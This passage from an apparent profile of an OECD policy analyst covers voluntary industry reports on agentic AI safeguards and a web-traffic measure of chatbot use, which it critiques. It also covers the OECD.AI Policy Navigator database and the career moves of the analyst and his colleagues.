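A newer OECD source draws on a reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Organisations in the scheme all answer the same questions about their safeguards. Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, two other contributors to the AI Wonk, analysed 31 of these reports in *Governing agentic AI*, a post of 1 December 2026. Of the 26 organisations that build or deploy agents, 20 described specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight said they assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. These reports are also voluntary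 and self-described, but the common questions make gaps easier to see.

### Counting chatbot users

Interviews cannot show how many people use AI, and national surveys are slow. On 30 June 2026 Aranda, Jeff Mollins, Clemence Descubes and Rendtorff-Smith published a faster measure in *How people are using GenAI chatbots* on the AI Wonk. It uses web traffic estimates from the company Similarweb, which combines data from a panel of millions of internet users with figures from websites and public sources.

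For each country and month, the team counts the people who visited the websites of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, counting each person only once, and divides the total by the population. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, 20 million visit ChatGPT, 8 million visit Gemini, and 6 million visit both. Leaving Claude aside, the measure counts 22 million people, or 22%.

Across GPAI countries, the average share of the population using chatbots rose from roughly 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Mollins and colleagues call this "almost a third" of the population, though 28% is closer to a quarter. The rate more than doubled in Japan and Türkiye. In Singapore, which had the highest rate, it rose from 36% to 63%. Over half of people aged 25 to 34 used a chatbot in February 2026, against about 8% of those aged 65 and over, but the share of visitors aged 35 or over grew from 38% to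 48% in two years.

The team tested the measure by comparing its country figures with two other sets. The correlation was 0.63 with a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and 0.78 with estimates by Microsoft. A correlation of 1 would mean that the figures rise and fall exactly in line, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Mollins and colleagues call their measure "strongly aligned" with both. That is fair for Microsoft but generous for Eurostat, since a correlation of 0.63 means that one set of figures accounts statistically for only about 40% of the variation in the other.

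The three estimates are fairly close. The team's average for the last quarter of 2025 was 27%, Microsoft's average was 30%, and Eurostat found just under 33% in the EU. Some difference is to be expected because Eurostat surveyed people aged 16 to 74 and counted anyone who had used generative AI in the previous three months, while the new measure tracks use month by month as a share of the whole population, including small children.

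The measure's biggest gap is that it covers only websites. If people switch from the ChatGPT website to the phone app, the rate falls even though they use the chatbot as much as before. It also leaves out AI inside other software and direct connections between programs and models, which much business use relies on. An agent that handles invoices, for example, would not be counted. The measure shows how the public's use of chatbot websites is changing, but it is too narrow to track the agents Aranda was writing about in the same year. Nine countries, including Estonia and Costa Rica, had too little data to produce a rate.

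### A database of national policies

Aranda had also worked on public data the year before. On 10 July 2025 he and Choi published *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, a short post about a database of governments' AI policies. The Navigator replaced an older OECD.AI database and made it easier for officials to submit information and for readers to find it. It was first called the Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN), the name Price (2025) used when he reported the launch in *Research Tools*.

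By April 2026, *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) covered more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. People drafting a national AI strategy can use it to see what other countries have tried. National contact points submit the information, so a country may appear more active than another because its official reports more diligently. The post shows that Aranda helped present the database, but not that he designed it.

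### His present post

Aranda works in the OECD's Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies, part of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. The latest dated evidence of this is the September 2026 paper, which PyTorchKR says he co-wrote as a member of that division. His most specific recent title, "Senior Economist/Policy Analyst", comes from the March 2025 meeting summary.

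In January 2026, his OECD profile gave his title as "Policy Analyst" and listed one expert group, on AI incidents. It listed his interests as technology, social inclusion and policy. The text has barely changed in years and does not mention agents, so it is a poor guide to his current work.

The career of Karine Perset, his most frequent co-author, is easier to follow. In 2021 she was an economist and policy analyst who ran the AI Policy Observatory, according to a speaker profile for the OECD's *International conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*. In 2022 she headed the AI unit of the Digital Economy Policy Division, according to the OECD's *Karine Perset*. By the GPAI summit in Serbia in 2024 she was acting head of the new AI division, according to the OECD's *Karine Laurence PERSET*. She still held that title in April 2025, according to *Karine PERSET* (2025),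 a contributor profile from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). By November 2025 her OECD.AI profile, *Karine Perset*, listed her as deputy head and included five expert groups, among them the one on incidents.

Rendtorff-Smith became head of the division in January 2026. According to her profile, *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*, she came from Denmark's mission to the United Nations, where she was chief adviser on technology, peace and security, and had earlier led applied research on AI policy at MIT. Within six months she had published two posts with Aranda, one on AI agents and one on chatbot use.

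Perset's promotions changed how she and Aranda work together. They were both lead drafters of the 2025 framework for reporting incidents. For the February 2026 paper, Aranda and Sugimoto prepared the text, while Perset and Audrey Plonk, the directorate's deputy director, gave strategic direction.
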